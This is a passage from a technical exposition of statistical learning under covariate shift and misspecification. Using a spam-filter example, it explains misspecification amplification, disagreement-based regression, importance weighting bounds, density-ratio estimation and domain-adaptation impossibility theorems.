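More data cannot help, because it only lets the engineer estimate each rule's average error under P more precisely. Kind B has a weight of 5% in that average, so small gains on kind A can offset large errors on kind B. Amortila and colleagues call the result *misspecification amplification*. By contrast, in the part that depends on n, the factor C only reduces the effective sample size, which the company can make up for by collecting more messages.

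### A flat rule and a lopsided rule

Amortila and colleagues prove that ERM can perform this badly, using a class of only two rules. In the filter example, suppose customers are evenly split on every message, so f* is 0.5 everywhere.

| | Flat rule | Lopsided rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score for kind A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Score for kind B | 0.55 | 0.723 |
| Risk under P | 0.00250 | 0.00249 |
| Risk under Q | 0.0025 | 0.0497 |

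The lopsided rule is exact on kind A, and its error on kind B is just under √20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.224. Its squared error on kind B is about 0.05, and kind B makes up a twentieth of the training messages, so the rule's risk under P is just under 0.0025. With enough data, ERM picks the lopsided rule, and its risk under Q is about twenty times that of the flat rule.

ERM would need an enormous sample to detect such a small difference under P. If the lopsided rule's error on kind B is 0.2 instead, its risk under P is 0.0020, and ERM picks it about 80% of the time with 10,000 messages and 99.6% of the time with 100,000. Its risk under Q is still 16 times that of the flat rule, so more data make ERM more likely to pick the rule that is worse under Q.

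Two familiar alternatives to ERM do not solve the problem. The *star algorithm* may return a mixture of ERM's choice and another rule. With an error of 0.224 on kind B, it mixes the two rules equally, which gives a risk under Q of about 0.019, or 7.5 times that of the flat rule. Another method picks the rule with the smallest maximum error on the training labels. It would choose the flat rule here, but it can fail when labels are noisy. For example, if a quarter of customers want to block a message, the correct rule gives it a score of 0.25. Once one customer has marked it "block", that rule's largest error is 0.75, while a rule that scores the message 0.5 has a largest error of 0.5. The method then picks the wrong rule, however many labels follow.

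### Comparing rules only where they disagree

The lopsided rule beats the flat one in training because it is 0.05 closer to the truth on kind A. Amortila and colleagues' remedy, *disagreement-based regression*, ignores advantages of about that size. It uses a threshold τ = 3s, which is 0.15 for the filter, and computes a penalty for each rule h in three steps.

1. For another rule g in H, keep only the training messages on which the scores of h and g differ by at least τ.
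2. On those messages, add up the squared loss of h minus the squared loss of g, and divide by n.
3. Repeat this for every g in H. The penalty of h is the largest result.

The method returns the rule with the smallest penalty:

penalty(h) = max over g in H of (1/n) × Σ [(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where the sum covers only the messages with |h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ.

Ideally, the engineer would compare each rule with h₀ alone, but nobody knows which rule h₀ is. Since h₀ is in H, the maximum over all g in H includes it. The subtraction is necessary because each g selects a different set of messages, and some sets are larger or divide customers more than others. Without it, a rule could get a high penalty just because customers disagree about the messages in one of these sets.

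In the example, the two rules differ by 0.05 on kind A and by 0.173 on kind B, so only kind B counts towards the penalty. The lopsided rule's squared error on kind B is 0.047 larger than the flat rule's, and multiplying this by kind B's 5% share gives a penalty of about 0.0024. The flat rule's penalty is 0, from comparing it with itself. The method therefore picks the flat rule, and a sample of 10,000 messages, about 500 of them kind B, makes this choice almost certain.

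In general, wherever h and h₀ differ by at least 3s, h is at least 2s from the truth, because h₀ is within s of it. So h₀ is closer to the truth on every message that counts in their comparison, and h₀'s penalty is zero apart from sampling error. The chosen rule's penalty is no larger, so its comparison with h₀ must also be near zero. Each message in that comparison adds at least 3s² on average, so it can include only a few messages. The chosen rule is therefore within 4s of the truth except on a small share of the training distribution, and the bound on that share shrinks like 1/n.

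The factor C now multiplies only the part that shrinks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has

R_Q ≤ 17s² + 160C(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (3n).

Squaring 4s contributes 16 of the 17. If s = 0 and the engineer picks a small enough threshold, the method has the same 1/n rate as ERM.

### What the method costs

For the filter, 17s² is 0.0425, only slightly below ERM's worst case of 0.05. The advantage is clearer for larger shifts. If kind B made up 1% of the training messages, C would be 100 and ERM's risk under Q could come close to 0.25 even with unlimited data, while the limit for disagreement-based regression would still be 0.0425. A threshold of 2s reduces the factor from 17 to 10, but the proof then gives only a 1/√n rate for the other term. Amortila and colleagues do not know the smallest factor that any method can achieve.

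The bound also needs a lot of data because of its constants. With 10,000 messages it is vacuous, because the second term alone is 1.9. With a million messages the bound is 0.061, compared with 0.156 for ERM.

The engineer also needs to know s to set the threshold. A threshold that is too high is safe but weakens the guarantee. Amortila and colleagues propose trying thresholds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and listing the rules with a penalty close to zero for each one. The engineer lowers the threshold as long as some rule appears on every list so far, and then uses such a rule. This gives almost the same guarantee as knowing s.

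The method's most serious drawback is the computation it requires. Comparing every pair of the 2^20 rules takes about a million times as many steps as running ERM, and listing the pairs is impossible for a neural network. Gradient-based training is also difficult because the penalty jumps whenever a message enters or leaves the set on which two rules disagree. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, and they report no experiments with it.

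Some evidence suggests that the difficulty goes beyond this method. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and if no model in its class matches the true distribution of texts, its errors can build up over a long text. Rohatgi (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, shows that the learned model can be worse than the best model in the class by a factor that grows with the length of the text under ordinary next-token prediction. Even a more robust version of the training objective cannot avoid growth in proportion to the length, and for a simple class of linear models, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor below every fixed power of the length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) confirms that standard likelihood training can amplify the error in proportion to the length even with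 infinite data, but adds that the learner has enough information to avoid this. The cause is not covariate shift in the sense of this section, but under both covariate shift and next-token prediction, the known ways to avoid amplification take far more computation than standard training.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Requiring the pointwise misspecification s to be small is a strong assumption. If no rule in H is within 0.5 of the truth on one rare type of message, then s is at least 0.5, even if some rule in H is perfect on everything else. A more natural assumption would be that some rule in H has a small average error under P.

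That weaker assumption is not enough to guarantee a low risk under Q, as the two-rule example shows. If we remove the flat rule from H, only the lopsided rule is left. Its average squared error under P is still below 0.0025, so the weaker assumption holds at the same level as before. But a method that must return a rule from H will return the lopsided one, whose risk under Q is about 0.05.

Assuming a small average error under Q does not help either, at least for a learner who does not know Q. Suppose H contains the lopsided rule and a second rule that is exact on kind B but off by 0.3 on kind A. The second rule is perfect for the test messages, but nothing in the training data gives a reason to choose it. A pointwise bound on misspecification works because it guarantees one rule that is acceptable on both kinds of message. It also fits existing neural network theory, which usually bounds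 a network's distance from a target function at the worst input.

### Learning from a log of past decisions

In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes a series of actions. Each action earns a reward and affects the next *state*, the situation in which the program has to act. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the *offline* version, the program learns only from a log of past decisions. This makes distribution shift hard to avoid, because a better policy will usually lead to states and actions that are rare in the log.

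The *concentrability coefficient* corresponds to C here. It is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration makes a state-action pair more likely than it is in the log. A weaker condition bounds this factor only for the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a finite coefficient for that policy is enough when the program can keep a separate estimate for every state, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour in the log.

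When there are too many states to estimate each one separately, the program fits a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward of an action in a state, from some class H. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a finite concentrability coefficient is then no longer enough, because even if H contains the true value function, no method can always estimate a policy's value from a number of samples polynomial in the coefficient, ln|H| and the other problem parameters.

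Amortila and colleagues therefore add a condition. The program trains its value function by regression, and the target for each logged action is the immediate reward plus the value that the function itself assigns to the next state. They assume that, for every function in H, some function in H is within s of this target at every state and action. They then use disagreement-based regression in place of the usual kind. Let a reward lose a fixed share of its value with each step of delay, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Ignoring constants and a term that shrinks as the log grows, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

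s / (1 − γ), compared with s√C / (1 − γ) for the standard method.

With s = 0.05, C = 20 and γ = 0.9, the two values are 0.5 and 2.2, and no policy's total reward can exceed 10. The square root appears because the shortfall depends on the error rather than its square.

When a perfect rule existed, measures based only on the errors of rules in H improved on C. Reinforcement learning has such a measure too, the *Bellman transfer coefficient*. But earlier lower bounds, which Amortila and colleagues extend to the offline setting, show that when the log is good only by this measure, an error of order s times the square root of the coefficient is unavoidable. To avoid amplification, the log has to cover the states and actions themselves, not just the errors that functions in H can make.

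Later work applies the pointwise assumption to methods that train language models on human feedback, which penalise departures from a reference policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for this setting with an explicit term for s. The algorithm needs s as an input, and the theorem for multi-step tasks assumes that its confidence bounds hold instead of proving it.

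### Classes and training data that limit the damage

In the two-rule example, ERM could get kind A exactly right only by making a large error on kind B. If we add a third rule that gives kind A a score of 0.50 and kind B a score of 0.55, ERM picks it because its risk under P is 0.000125, and its risk under Q is only 0.0025. The amplification disappears because ERM can now improve its scores on kind A without changing those on kind B.

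Maran and Szepesvári, in *Beyond Least Squares* (2025), make this precise for rules that are weighted sums of fixed features. With unlimited data, ERM then turns the true function f* into a fitted function Fit(f*), and this operation has two useful properties. It leaves any rule in H unchanged, and the fit of a sum is the sum of the fits. Therefore

Fit(f*) = Fit(h₀) + Fit(f* − h₀) = h₀ + Fit(f* − h₀).

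The *Lebesgue constant* Λ is the largest factor by which fitting can increase a function's maximum absolute value. Since |f* − h₀| ≤ s at every input, the fitted rule is within Λs of h₀ and within (1 + Λ)s of the truth everywhere. This bound does not depend on C, so it holds for any test distribution on the same inputs.

The value of Λ depends on the features and on P. For d features that satisfy standard conditions, it is at most √d, and some sets of features come close to that limit. But for sine and cosine waves with up to 1,000 frequencies and uniform P, Λ is only about 4, compared with a general limit of about 45. Adding features reduces s but may increase Λ. *Finite Sample Bounds for Non-Parametric Regression* (2024) points out that s can go to zero while √d × s does not, so the general limit may guarantee nothing useful, however many features the engineer adds. For waves, Λ grows only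 logarithmically with d.

Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, extend the analysis to kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many features. They prove logarithmic growth for some one-dimensional kernels but construct others that reach the square-root limit. When the learner chooses its own inputs, their method divides the input space into regions and fits each one separately. Under some conditions on the kernel, this removes the extra factor because errors in one region no longer distort the fit in another.

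The choice of training inputs can also help. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) splits a rule's risk under Q into the risk of the best rule in H, the squared distance between the two rules, and a cross term that is negative when their errors partly cancel. For the lopsided rule, these terms are 0.0025, 0.0299 and 0.0173, so the errors add up. The paper's method chooses training inputs that are informative, resemble the test inputs and are likely to make errors cancel. In tests with deliberately wrong models, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, it had lower test error than three alternatives. In two of the three tests, its training inputs differed more from the test inputs than the other methods' did, so the size of the shift alone does not determine the error.

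Their theorem helps ERM less than the experiments suggest. It lowers the bound when the cross term under P is positive, but with unlimited data ERM's cross term cannot be positive, because the rule it selects would then have a higher risk under P than the best rule.

None of these results requires the learner to know Q exactly. An engineer who does know which messages the filter will face can weight each training message by its density ratio. Liu and Guo (2025) prove in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* that kernel methods with these weights can learn at optimal or nearly optimal rates under suitable conditions, including in some cases where the true function lies outside the class. In the two-rule example, kind B messages get a weight of 20 and kind A messages a weight of 0, so with enough data ERM picks the flat rule.

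## Reweighting the training data towards a known test distribution

An engineer who knows both distributions can correct the training average directly. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

and then runs ERM on the weighted losses. Write loss(h, x) for the expected loss of rule h on input x, which under covariate shift is the same in training and test. The weighted loss then has the expected value

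Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × loss(h, x) = Σ Q(x) × loss(h, x) = R_Q(h).

The weighted average over the training sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q, provided that P(x) > 0 wherever Q(x) > 0.

The filter that mislabels 1% of kind A and 30% of kind B makes about 150 errors on the 500 kind B messages. With weights of 20 for kind B and 0 for kind A, its weighted empirical risk is about 20 × 150/10,000 = 0.30, which matches its risk under Q. Its ordinary empirical risk is only about 0.0245.

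A sample with 530 kind B messages would give about 0.318 instead, only because it contains more of them. *Normalised* weights avoid this by dividing by the total weight in the sample, but they introduce a small bias. With either version, ERM picks the filter with the fewest errors on kind B, so the other 95% of the labelled messages have no effect on its choice.

### When the weights are worth it

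*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) established which weights are best for maximum likelihood in large samples. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the observed label as its loss. The density ratio is the best weight if the model class is misspecified, but equal weights are best if the class contains the true distribution of labels given inputs, in which case deleting data would be a mistake.

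Tian (2024) explains the result about equal weights in *Lecture 3*. At every input, the true model has the lowest expected loss of any model in the class. It therefore has the lowest risk under every distribution of inputs, so training on P already targets the right model and the weights only add variance. When the truth lies outside the class, ERM without weights can converge to the wrong model, as it did with the lopsided rule.

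Suppose the engineer fits a single number to all messages, the share of customers who want to block a message. If that share is about half for both kinds, the plain average of 10,000 labels has a standard error of 0.005. The weighted average uses about 500 labels and has a standard error of 0.022, so its expected squared error is 20 times as large. If the share is higher for kind B than for kind A by some gap g, the plain average is off by 0.95g on kind B however many labels there are. Weighting then gives a lower expected squared error once g exceeds about 2.3 percentage points with 10,000 messages, or 0.23 percentage points with a million. Shimodaira likewise found that weights between equal and full are better for moderate samples, and chose them using an estimate of the expected loss.

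His result on equal weights compared only weighted estimators, and only in the limit, so it left open whether another method could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a broad family of models with finitely many parameters, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, given enough data. The error also depends on a milder quantity than the density ratio. For a straight line through the origin, the error grows with the ratio of the average of x² under Q to its average under P. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 1 in training and 2 in the test, this ratio is 4, although the density ratio is unbounded. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases, if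 the density ratio is bounded.

### What uneven weights cost

Weighted losses vary more than ordinary ones, so the finite-class bound needs a measure of that variation. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), use the second moment of the weights, which is the average of w² under P:

E_P[w²] = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x))² = Σ Q(x) × w(x).

The second moment of the weights equals the average weight of a test input, so it is at most the density ratio bound C. Its logarithm is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, a standard measure of how far Q is from P. For the filter, the second moment and C are both 20.

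The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the weighted loss of one rule. That loss lies between 0 and C, and its variance is at most E_P[w²] because the unweighted loss never exceeds 1. The union bound over H then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule h in H,

R_Q(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2C(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (3n) + sqrt(2 × E_P[w²] × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n).

For the filter with 10,000 messages, the last two terms are 0.022 and 0.260, so a filter's risk under Q may exceed its weighted empirical risk by 28 percentage points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to losses between 0 and 20 would have given a bound of 59 points on this gap.

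If a perfect filter exists, weighted ERM finds one with a weighted empirical risk of zero, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 28%. The bound for plain ERM was 3.4%. Much of this gap comes from the proof. The variance of the weighted loss is also at most C × R_Q(h), so it shrinks as the rule gets better. Cortes and colleagues use this kind of limit in a finer version of the bound for a single rule, which, combined with the union bound, lowers 28% to about 11%. The counting argument behind plain ERM's 3.4% needs only the kind B messages, so it gives 3.4% for weighted ERM too.

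Weighted ERM still loses the information that messages of kind A could provide. Suppose every filter that mislabels more than 1% of kind B also mislabels more than 1% of kind A. Plain ERM then needs only 1,686 messages for 1% error under Q, while the bound for weighted ERM remains 33,700.

When no filter is perfect, the comparison reverses. The usual three-step comparison gives 27 million messages for 1% excess risk with the weighted bound, against 140 million with the conversion for plain ERM, and the weighted bound makes no assumption about which filters H contains. It still requires more than the 7 million messages that would include enough of kind B for an ordinary bound, because the second moment allows for a filter that errs on everything and for chance variation in the number of kind B messages.

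The second moment cannot simply be dropped. Cortes and colleagues prove that if H contains a rule that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed positive probability, the weighted empirical risk of some rule differs from its test risk by sqrt((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more. For the filter, this lower bound is about 2.2 percentage points.

### Very large weights

The largest weight can be much larger than the second moment. Suppose that 99% of test messages are of kind B and 1% are of a kind so rare in training that its weight is 1,000. The second moment is only 30, but the term containing C is now 1.12, so the bound is vacuous.

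For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only the weights' second moment to be finite. It also covers infinite hypothesis classes, but it shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

With a finite class one can keep the faster rate. A weighted loss is never negative, so a few huge weights can push the average far above its expected value but not far below it. Since e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 for every z ≥ 0, the argument behind Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities gives

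Pr(weighted empirical risk < R_Q(h) − t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2 × E_P[w²])).

The term with C therefore disappears from the bound, and the example with a weight of 1,000 has a margin of 0.32. The best rule's weighted risk may still be too high by chance. Chebyshev's inequality bounds this error using the same second moment, though with a worse dependence on δ.

These guarantees no longer apply if the second moment of the weights is infinite. For two normal distributions, it is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test one. Cortes and colleagues ran weighted ERM on mixtures of such distributions, with ratios above and below this limit. The error fell quickly as the sample grew at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

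Their extreme case has a training standard deviation of 1 and a test standard deviation of 10, with both distributions centred at zero. A training point four standard deviations out then counts as much as 2,750 points at the centre, and a sample of 10,000 contains a point at least that far out about half the time. One or two points can therefore decide which rule ERM returns. Normalising the weights does not fix this, because the largest weight still dominates the total.

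Many practitioners cap the weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some bias. In the experiment at a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging the weights within groups of examples with similar weights worked better. This is plain ERM with one group and full weighting with one group per example. Cortes and colleagues chose the number of groups by cross-validation and reached a low error with fewer examples than full weighting did.

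### Estimating the weights

So far the engineer has known the ratio. Usually the company would have labelled messages from P, unlabelled messages from Q, and no formula for either distribution. Let ŵ be an estimate of w. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the resulting error in two:

R_Q(h) − weighted empirical risk = E_P[(w − ŵ) × loss] + (E_P[ŵ × loss] − weighted empirical risk).

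The bracketed part is sampling error, which shrinks with more labelled data, while the other part is a bias that remains. If the engineer's estimate gives kind B a weight of 15 and kind A a weight of 0.26, the filter with 30% error on kind B will appear to have a risk of about 0.23, no matter how many messages people label.

Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio. They force its weights to average 1 over the training data, as true density ratios do, and penalise a large second moment. A PAC-Bayes bound on the weighted risk then holds at all sample sizes at once, with a small extra term that grows like sqrt(ln ln n), so the engineer may watch the results and stop when they look good. In their tests, the weighted rules had lower test error than unweighted ERM and than rules weighted by older ratio estimators. The version of the bound for one fixed sample size failed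 in one experiment on real data, and the failures across data splits correlated with the amount of label shift. They take this to confirm that the theorem needs covariate shift. A company with no labelled test messages cannot check for label shift, and it cannot compute the bias either, since that requires the true ratio.

Most theory of ratio estimation assumes a bounded ratio. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, instead estimate the *relative* ratio, which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q and is at most 2 when the mixture is even. They cap the estimate just below its limit and convert it back to an ordinary ratio. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors. For kind B, the relative ratio is 1.905, and an estimate of 1.92 gives a weight of 24 instead of 20.

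They prove that kernel regression with these weights learns at nearly the rate possible with the true ratio, given enough unlabelled data. If every moment of the ratio is finite, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows like n², where n is the number of labelled examples, for the roughest relative ratios they allow, and more slowly for smoother ones. With 10,000 labelled messages, n² is 100 million unlabelled messages, ignoring constants. Their proof also requires the class to contain the true function, in which case the weights may be unnecessary.

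Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) argue in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that an unweighted estimator that learns well under the training distribution P can learn almost as well under the test distribution Q, even when the density ratio is unbounded. Suppose inputs x > 0 have density e^(−x) under P and x × e^(−x) under Q, so the ratio is x. The largest of 10,000 training inputs is usually around 10. Regions with a much larger ratio are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the test error, and elsewhere the ratio is at most a multiple of ln n, where n is the number of training inputs. In some of their simulations, the unweighted estimator did better than one weighted by the true ratio.

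### Relying less on the ratio

*Doubly robust* estimation adds a *pilot*, a preliminary prediction f₀ of the label. The method treats the pilot's predictions as labels for the unlabelled test inputs, then uses the weighted training data to correct for the pilot's mistakes. For each rule h, it computes

average over test inputs of (f₀ − h)² + average over training examples of ŵ × [(y − h)² − (f₀ − h)²]

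and picks the rule with the smallest total. If the ratio is right, the two terms with f₀ cancel on average. If the pilot is right, the correction is the same for every rule on average, so errors in ŵ do no harm.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, prove that the bias in the test error is at most four times the product of the ratio's error and the pilot's error, both measured under P. If each error shrinks only like n^(−1/4), the product shrinks like n^(−1/2), whereas plain weighting needs the ratio's error alone to shrink like n^(−1/2). They also claim a 1/n rate for models with finitely many parameters, however bad both estimates are. This cannot hold in general, because when the weights are close to zero everywhere, the method ignores the training labels and returns the pilot with its errors. Both results again assume that the class contains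 the truth.

*TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) addresses the misspecified case without estimating a ratio. It fits the sum of two functions, f and b, to the labelled training data, and adds a penalty of λ times the average of b² over the unlabelled test inputs. The engineer then discards b and uses f. The function b can fit whatever f does not, but the penalty for this is small only where test inputs are rare. In the filter example, b incurs no penalty on kind A, so errors there no longer affect the choice of f.

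With unlimited data and a flexible enough b, this amounts to choosing f by its squared error under Q, with each input's error multiplied by

P(x) / (P(x) + λQ(x)).

This factor never exceeds 1. A small λ brings the criterion close to the risk under Q, and a very large λ brings it close to plain ERM. A small λ also loosens the finite-sample bound, which multiplies the effective number of labelled examples by λ.

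In one experiment, training and test inputs had 4,096 dimensions and followed normal distributions whose centres were up to 3 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the second moment of the exact density ratio is e^9, or about 8,100, and there were only 1,024 labelled examples. Weighting by this ratio got worse quickly as the shift grew, while TILT was the most stable of the methods compared. On darkened and blurred photographs, a deliberately small network also did better with TILT than with plain training once the shift was moderate.

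These comparisons used labelled examples from the test distribution (128 in the high-dimensional experiment) to choose λ and other settings, although TILT is meant for cases where no such labels exist. The bound also controls only the error after multiplication by the factor above. That factor is zero at test inputs where P(x) is zero, so f can be completely wrong there without affecting the guarantee.

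## Test inputs that never occurred in training

Weights can scale up only the examples the engineer already has. Suppose kind B never occurs under P, but the test messages are still all of kind B. Then every training message gets a weight of zero, and the density ratio is infinite at every test message.

### Where the proof breaks

When kind B was rare, the probability that a bad rule labels all n training examples correctly was at most e^(−rεn), where r is the weight ratio. If kind B never occurs in training, r = 0 and this limit is e^0 = 1 for every n. The union bound over the filters still holds, but it equals 1,048,576 and does not shrink as n grows.

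A better proof would not extend the guarantee to inputs that never occurred in training, as an example from Aaronson and colleagues shows. Someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. One rule returns x, and another returns x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. When the pixel is red, y is 0 and the two rules agree, so both have zero empirical risk for any sample size n. They give opposite answers for every photograph in which the pixel is yellow.

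With only these two candidates, 369 photographs would guarantee 1% error if there were no shift, but with the shift ERM may return a rule that is wrong about every test photograph. Nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail like this, although a neural network can represent both rules almost equally easily. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the explanation must lie in which rules a learning method favours by default, and they propose a preference for rules that use few features.

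The message filter can have the same defect. Suppose one of the twenty switches only reverses the verdict on every kind B message. The 2^20 filters then form 2^19 pairs whose members agree on every training message and disagree on every test message. If one filter in a pair is consistent, so is the other. Their risks under Q add up to 1, so choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected risk of 1/2, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst-case expected risk.

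### Two impossibility theorems

The engineer could tell from unlabelled test messages that the messages have changed, but not which twin is right. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what else a learner needs if it has labelled examples from P, unlabelled examples from Q and no test labels. The learner succeeds if its risk under Q is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.

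"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small *discrepancy* and a small *joint risk*. The discrepancy is the largest difference between P and Q, over all pairs of rules in H, in the probability that the two rules disagree. The joint risk λ is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single rule h in H achieves. A small discrepancy and a small joint risk are together sufficient, as the next derivation shows. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

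In both theorems, one can choose P and the test inputs in advance so that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the inputs gives the learner a risk of at least 1/2 under Q with probability at least 1/2. The labelling satisfies covariate shift and keeps the remaining quantity (the discrepancy in one theorem, the joint risk in the other) as small as one likes. The theorem with a small discrepancy covers every class of finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs. The theorem with a small joint risk requires a class that behaves like a set of at least three cut-offs on some set of inputs.

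A small discrepancy is not enough. Suppose spam scores are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and each filter blocks messages at or above some cut-off. Training messages are spread evenly over the odd scores, and people label them all "pass". Test messages are spread evenly over the even scores. Two cut-offs disagree only on the scores between them, where the numbers of odd and even scores differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is at most 1/500. Covariate shift holds trivially because no score occurs in both training and test.

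The labels of the even scores are still undetermined. People may want to pass all the test messages or block all of them, and the learner's data look the same in both cases. Whatever rule the learner returns, it misclassifies each test message in exactly one of the two cases, so its test risks in the two cases add up to 1. For every pair of samples, the test risk is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the cases, so in at least one case it is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. If people want to block the test messages, no cut-off has a joint risk below 1, although some cut-off is perfect for the training messages and another is perfect for the test messages.

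A small joint risk is not enough. In the twin filters example, the joint risk is zero whichever twin is right, but the discrepancy is 1. For cut-offs, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a construction in which reweighting also fails. Suppose training scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people label every training message "pass" except those scoring between 0.97 and 0.99, which they label "block". All test messages score above 0.99, and as before none has exactly the same score as a training message. Plain ERM picks the cut-off 0.97, which mislabels 1% of the training messages, because blocking nothing would mislabel 2%. If an engineer reweights the sample towards the test scores, only the training messages above 0.99 count. These are all labelled "pass", so the reweighted filter blocks nothing.

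| | People want the test messages | People don't want them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint risk λ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Risk under Q of plain ERM | 1 | 0 |
| Risk under Q after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

The training messages and the unlabelled test messages are the same in both columns, so no learner can tell which column applies. Requiring every test input to be possible in training doesn't help either, because one can give each missing score a training probability so small that a sample of the given size will almost certainly not contain it.

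If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a large enough sample will contain them all, and the theorem with a small discrepancy no longer applies. The trillion-message example in the discussion of rare inputs is the theorem's finite counterpart. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, in some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled test inputs, with no more labelled examples than the VC dimension normally requires.

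### A bound from the triangle inequality

Write D_P(h, g) for the probability under P that rules h and g give different labels, and D_Q(h, g) for the same under Q. Then

disc = max over h and g in H of |D_Q(h, g) − D_P(h, g)|.

Let h* be the rule with the lowest joint risk. For any rule h in H,

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then for any hypothesis h and a fixed reference hypothesis h*,

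R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + D_Q(h, h*)
≤ R_Q(h*) + D_P(h, h*) + disc
≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(h*) + R_P(h) + disc
= R_P(h) + disc + λ,

where D_P and D_Q are the expected disagreement between h and h* under each distribution, disc is an upper bound on the difference between D_P and D_Q, and λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*).

The first step holds because wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The second follows from the definition of the discrepancy, and the third holds because wherever two rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the bound in this form in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). In *Domain Adaptation* (2009), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the distance to other loss functions and introduced the name "discrepancy distance".

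The discrepancy involves no labels, so the engineer can estimate it by counting how often two filters disagree on 10,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution. For one pair, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the estimate of D_Q − D_P is off by more than t to 2e^(−nt²). There are fewer than |H|²/2 pairs, about 550 billion for the message filter, and the union bound over all of them gives

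t = sqrt((2 ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Squaring the number of comparisons only doubles its logarithm. For the filter, t is 0.055. If the engineer first picks one filter and then compares it with all the others on fresh messages, there are only |H| pairs, and t falls to 0.042. The method also works for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, because the class of sets on which two rules disagree has at most twice the VC dimension of H. The total variation distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

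Suppose 98% of test messages come from P and 2% are of the unseen kind B. The twins disagree on exactly that 2%, and no pair gives a larger value, so the discrepancy is 0.02. If a perfect filter exists, the bound for ERM is 0.0017 + 0.02, or about 2.2%, plus the uncertainty in the estimate. The bound is small because getting every unseen message wrong adds at most 2 percentage points to the error.

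### Why the bound is often empty

The joint risk includes R_Q(h*), which depends on the test labels. In the example with odd and even scores, λ is 0 if people want the test messages and 1 if they don't. The data are identical in both cases, so no method can estimate λ without test labels or a further assumption. The engineer has to assume that one filter suits both kinds of message.

Ignoring λ is also dangerous. Reweighting the training data can make the sum of training risk and discrepancy small. In the table above, it reduces the discrepancy from 0.99 to almost nothing. But if people don't want the test messages, it also raises the joint risk from 0.01 to 1, because the reweighted sample contains only messages labelled "pass". Stavropoulos (2026) warns in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that reweighting can raise the joint risk arbitrarily in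 this way.

Even when λ is zero, the discrepancy can make the bound useless. The two cat-and-dog rules agree throughout training but disagree whenever the pixel is yellow, so the discrepancy is 1. Both rules have zero training risk, so the bound is the same for both. Since the XOR rule is wrong about every test photograph, the bound must be at least 1, even for the rule that ignores the pixel and makes no test errors. Aaronson and colleagues think the discrepancy is virtually never small in the cases that matter in practice.

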